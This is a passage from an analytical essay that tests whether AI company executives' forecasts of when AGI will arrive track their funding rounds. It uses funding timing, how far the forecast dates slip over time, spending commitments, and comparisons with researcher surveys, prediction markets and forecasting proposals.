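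| Event | Money raised | Period within 60 days of it |
|---|---|---|
| Round, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | March and April 2025 |
| Round, September 2025 | $13 billion | July to October 2025 |
| Round, February 2026 | $30 billion | Mid-December 2025 to mid-April 2026 |
| Round, May 2026 | $65 billion | April to late July 2026 |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | From mid-September 2026 |

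Together these periods cover about three-quarters of the time from March 2025 to the offering. Fundraising continued during the gaps too, because companies negotiate with investors for months before announcing a round. During the last gap, in August and early September 2026, Anthropic had already submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator.

We can check five forecasts from that time: Anthropic's submission to the White House in March 2025, co-founder Jack Clark's confirmation that September of the date it forecast, Amodei's essay of January 2026, an interview he gave that February, and his warnings of September 2026. Four of the five came within 60 days of a funding round, close to the 3.75 we would expect if the forecasts had been scattered at random. All five would do so by chance about 24% of the time.

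The test is harder still because companies often release new models around the same time as funding rounds. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced its $65 billion round and launched Claude Opus 4.8, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Anthropic*. To separate the effects of funding rounds and new models, researchers would need several cases of each without the other.

The content of an executive's statements around a funding round may be more informative than their timing. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from the month of the $30 billion round, Amodei said he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI". He put the speed-up from AI coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, and guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat that year. An executive who only wanted to excite investors would probably have left these remarks out, although admitting small doubts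 can also make the main claim more believable.

DeepMind doesn't depend on funding rounds, so it could serve as a comparison. Hassabis shortened his forecast during 2026, and Altman, whose company did need money, also shortened his. Around the start of September, Altman said that a year earlier he hadn't expected to be on a short path to superintelligence (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). This suggests that better models explain at least part of the change. But Hassabis isn't a perfect comparison, because Isomorphic Labs raised money in May 2026.

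### Does the date keep moving back?

Critics often say that AGI is always a few years away. We can test this by plotting the date an executive predicts against the date of the statement. The slope of the line is the number of years the prediction moved, divided by the number of years between the statements. The slope is 0 for an executive who sticks to one date and 1 for an executive who always says "three years from now". A negative slope means that the predicted date has moved earlier.

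| Speaker and date of statement | What was predicted | Predicted date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2022 | AGI | 2029 | About 7 |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 1.7 |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 1.3 |
| Amodei, 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour | 2025 or 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | 1 to 3 |
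| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 2027 to 2029 | 1 to 3 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | "Quite scary" capabilities | 2027 | 0.5 to 1 |

Between April 2024 and August 2026, Musk moved his predicted date back by 24 months in about 29 months, a slope of 0.8. He also changed the prediction itself, so Marcus isn't quite fair when he writes that all Musk did was "quietly push back the date". The new version leaves out physical work but requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task, and it isn't obvious which version would be harder to achieve.

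Another of Musk's predictions changed less in wording. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes Musk's 2024 guess that AI would exceed all humans combined in five years, or by 2029. In 2026, according to a column on the Chinese site Sina, Musk put the date at about 2031. The predicted date thus slipped by about two years in two years, a slope of about 1. This is the best evidence in either man's record that the predicted date recedes as time passes.

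However, the result depends on the starting year. In 2022 Musk said that AGI would most likely exist by 2029, according to Wadhwa and Marcus in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. By 2024 he had moved the date up to 2025. Critics can point out that his date has kept moving later since then, and defenders that it is still two years earlier than the one he gave in 2022.

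Musk shortened his forecast between 2022 and 2024, which fits the argument from incentives, because he founded xAI in 2023 and it raised $6 billion in May 2024. But OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between his two statements, and many people with no company to fund also shortened their forecasts.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million in 2024 and again in 2026, and says he never got a reply. An investor offered to raise the 2024 bet to $10 million. We can infer little from Musk's silence, because $10 million to someone worth $200 billion is like $5 to someone worth $100,000.

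Amodei's record is harder to interpret. He said "two or three years" in 2023 and "one to three" in 2026, but he was forecasting very different kinds of AI, so the two time frames aren't directly comparable. His 2023 forecast was the least ambitious, and Patel told him in 2026 that it had come true.

The forecasts of January 2025 and February 2026 are closer in meaning. Lockwood, who keeps notes on such predictions, quotes Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The middle of that range is the start of 2027. In the February 2026 interview he described his expectations in several ways:

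- He repeated his old hunch of "2026, maybe 2027", though he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. This gives a slope of 0.
- He guessed one to two years, which gives a slope of about 0.6.
- He widened the guess to one to three years, which gives a slope of about 1.

The same interview therefore supports both the critics and the defenders. By September he expected "quite scary" capabilities within six months to a year, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026). In a video linked from CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, although in February he had said that the technology was advancing roughly as he expected. He seems to have become more alarmed, but "quite scary" is too vague to show whether he had shortened his forecast for powerful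 AI.

Even a slope of 1 wouldn't prove that an executive was insincere. Suppose AGI depends on a breakthrough that has a 30% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within two years is then 51%, so an honest forecaster would say "probably within two years" every year until the breakthrough came. After many years without one, though, the forecaster should begin to doubt the 30%, because at that rate the chance of going seven years without a breakthrough is only 8%.

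### What executives say and plan in private

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' messages public. Nobody seems to have found one in which an executive gave colleagues a much later date for transformative AI than they gave the public, or any sworn testimony that anyone did so.

This is only weak evidence that the executives are sincere. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's founding promises and its change of structure, so the lawyers had little reason to look for private forecasts. If an executive were lying about dates, the case might have had a 20% chance of exposing it. On that assumption, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the executive was lying should lower it to 44% after the case exposed no lie.

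Spending plans may be better evidence of what a company believes, because it loses money if it plans around a date it doesn't believe. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if powerful AI was one to three years away. Amodei replied that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $10 billion and had been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, he said, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order enough computing power to match. But if it did so and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

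Amodei said he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He said the delay might be one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would be that long. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to order less, but it makes his belief harder to test. A company that expected powerful AI in 2027 and a long wait for revenue might order the same amount as one that expected it in 2030 and a short wait.

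The commitments Anthropic had signed by November 2026 don't settle the matter either. They came to $900 billion, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). So less than 8% of the spending falls in the year when Amodei expected AI to become frightening. But suppliers need a year or two to build a data centre, so Anthropic couldn't have brought most of the spending forward.

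Revenue projections are another kind of plan. Press reports in early 2025 put Anthropic's projected 2027 revenue at about $34.5 billion, which critics thought was very low for a company that expected to build a country of geniuses by then. A defender could say that Anthropic kept the figure low because investors wouldn't have believed a higher one, but this defense requires trusting the company when it says AGI is near and distrusting it when its figures imply otherwise. The projection turned out to be far too low, since Anthropic earned almost that much in the first nine months of 2026.

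Amodei has also talked about disease to different audiences. In his 2024 essay, he counted his forecast for medicine from the arrival of powerful AI. In the video for investors before the offering, he said that in less than ten years AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved problems, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). If that still requires powerful AI and then at least five years of medical research, as the essay suggested, powerful AI would have to arrive by about 2031.

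The prospectus seems to leave out any such date, but investors who watched the video could have worked out a rough one. The two audiences heard slightly different promises. The word "could" also makes the forecast hard to disprove. This pair is a reason to look at more, but it can't show a pattern by itself.

Amodei's calls for a slowdown conflict with what his company is reportedly doing. In September he said that slowing down might give researchers an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Two months later, a group said that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). This raises doubts about how far Anthropic would slow down on its own, but not about its timelines,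 because a company that expected powerful AI soon might well hurry.

### People with less at stake

Executives' forecasts are much earlier than most other people's. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, compare several kinds:

| Who or what | When AGI or something similar arrives |
|---|---|
| Leaders of leading laboratories | One to four years from early 2026 |
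| Prediction markets, and models based on computing trends | The 2030s |
| Large survey of AI researchers | 2047 (median) |

Self-interest could explain this gap, but so could the selection effect, better information inside the laboratories, or different questions. The researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Their answers to these two questions were 69 years apart, over three times the gap between the researchers and the executives.

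The survey also dates from 2023, so it doesn't reflect the three years of rapid progress since then. Its respondents had no shared financial interest in an early date, but that didn't make them accurate. They expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs only in 2025, although it probably already could in 2023.

Changes in forecasts over time are more useful than the gap between executives' and researchers' forecasts for judging whether self-interest drives what executives say. In a single year, researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, and prediction markets and computing models moved the same way. If only executives had shortened their forecasts, critics would have a strong case that self-interest was responsible. The outsiders had no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic to sell, though their forecasts aren't fully independent because they also hear what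 executives say.

Not everyone has changed their views. In September 2026 Marcus still seriously doubted that AI would be superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027. His reputation rests partly on his scepticism about language models, so he has a stake too.

In about October 2025, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set a test for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Under that test, the forecast fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do AI research without human help, or take over most remote office work and the remote work of scientific laboratories. The researcher gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

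The two sides disagree mostly about the next few years, which matter most for raising money. They are closer on the longer term. The Redwood researcher thought such powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, and Amodei put the chance at 90%.

Suppose someone finds the two forecasts equally credible. If powerful AI doesn't exist by July 2027, they should favour Redwood's forecast by 94 to 50, or about 65%. If it does exist, they should favour Anthropic's by 50 to 6, or about 89%. A miss would count against Anthropic's forecast but wouldn't discredit it, because an honest forecaster who gives events a 50% chance should expect half of them not to happen.

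### Could someone else make the forecasts?

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but full independence is hard to achieve. The researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their own report, though they directed the work and checked and revised the draft.

A project called Frontier Watch is trying to estimate AI progress without the laboratories' incentives. It combines measurements of what leading models can do with the judgement of outside experts to produce a "Singularity Index", a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the distance to the threshold of superintelligence AI has covered. Its creator admits that this threshold isn't well defined, that the group of experts is small, and that early scores are preliminary.

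The index has no date, so it doesn't replace executives' forecasts. A score of 0.6 could mean that superintelligence is one year away or twenty, depending on how hard the remaining work is. The index's creator argues that a real forecast needs a definition people can check, a date, and a penalty for being wrong, and the index doesn't meet that standard either.

Frontier Watch also has a commercial interest. Its publisher, Q16, gives away the basic score and charges for the analysis behind it. The creator discloses this interest and argues that it rewards accuracy and doesn't favour any particular date. That argument would be more convincing if customers could check the score's accuracy. Until they can, Q16 may gain more from persuading them that AI is advancing quickly and that the laboratories can't be trusted. Q16 has no funding round that depends on AGI, so its bias is probably smaller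 than a laboratory's.

A better way to protect forecasts from incentives is to pay people for accuracy. One common method, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance has an expected penalty of 0.24 if they say 60%, and 0.33 if they exaggerate and say 90%.

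This method works only when the outcome is known soon enough for the payment to matter. To avoid long waits, Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. If Amodei and Altman entered one and predicted what AI could do by the following December, listeners could compare their scores with those of forecasters who had no shares to sell.
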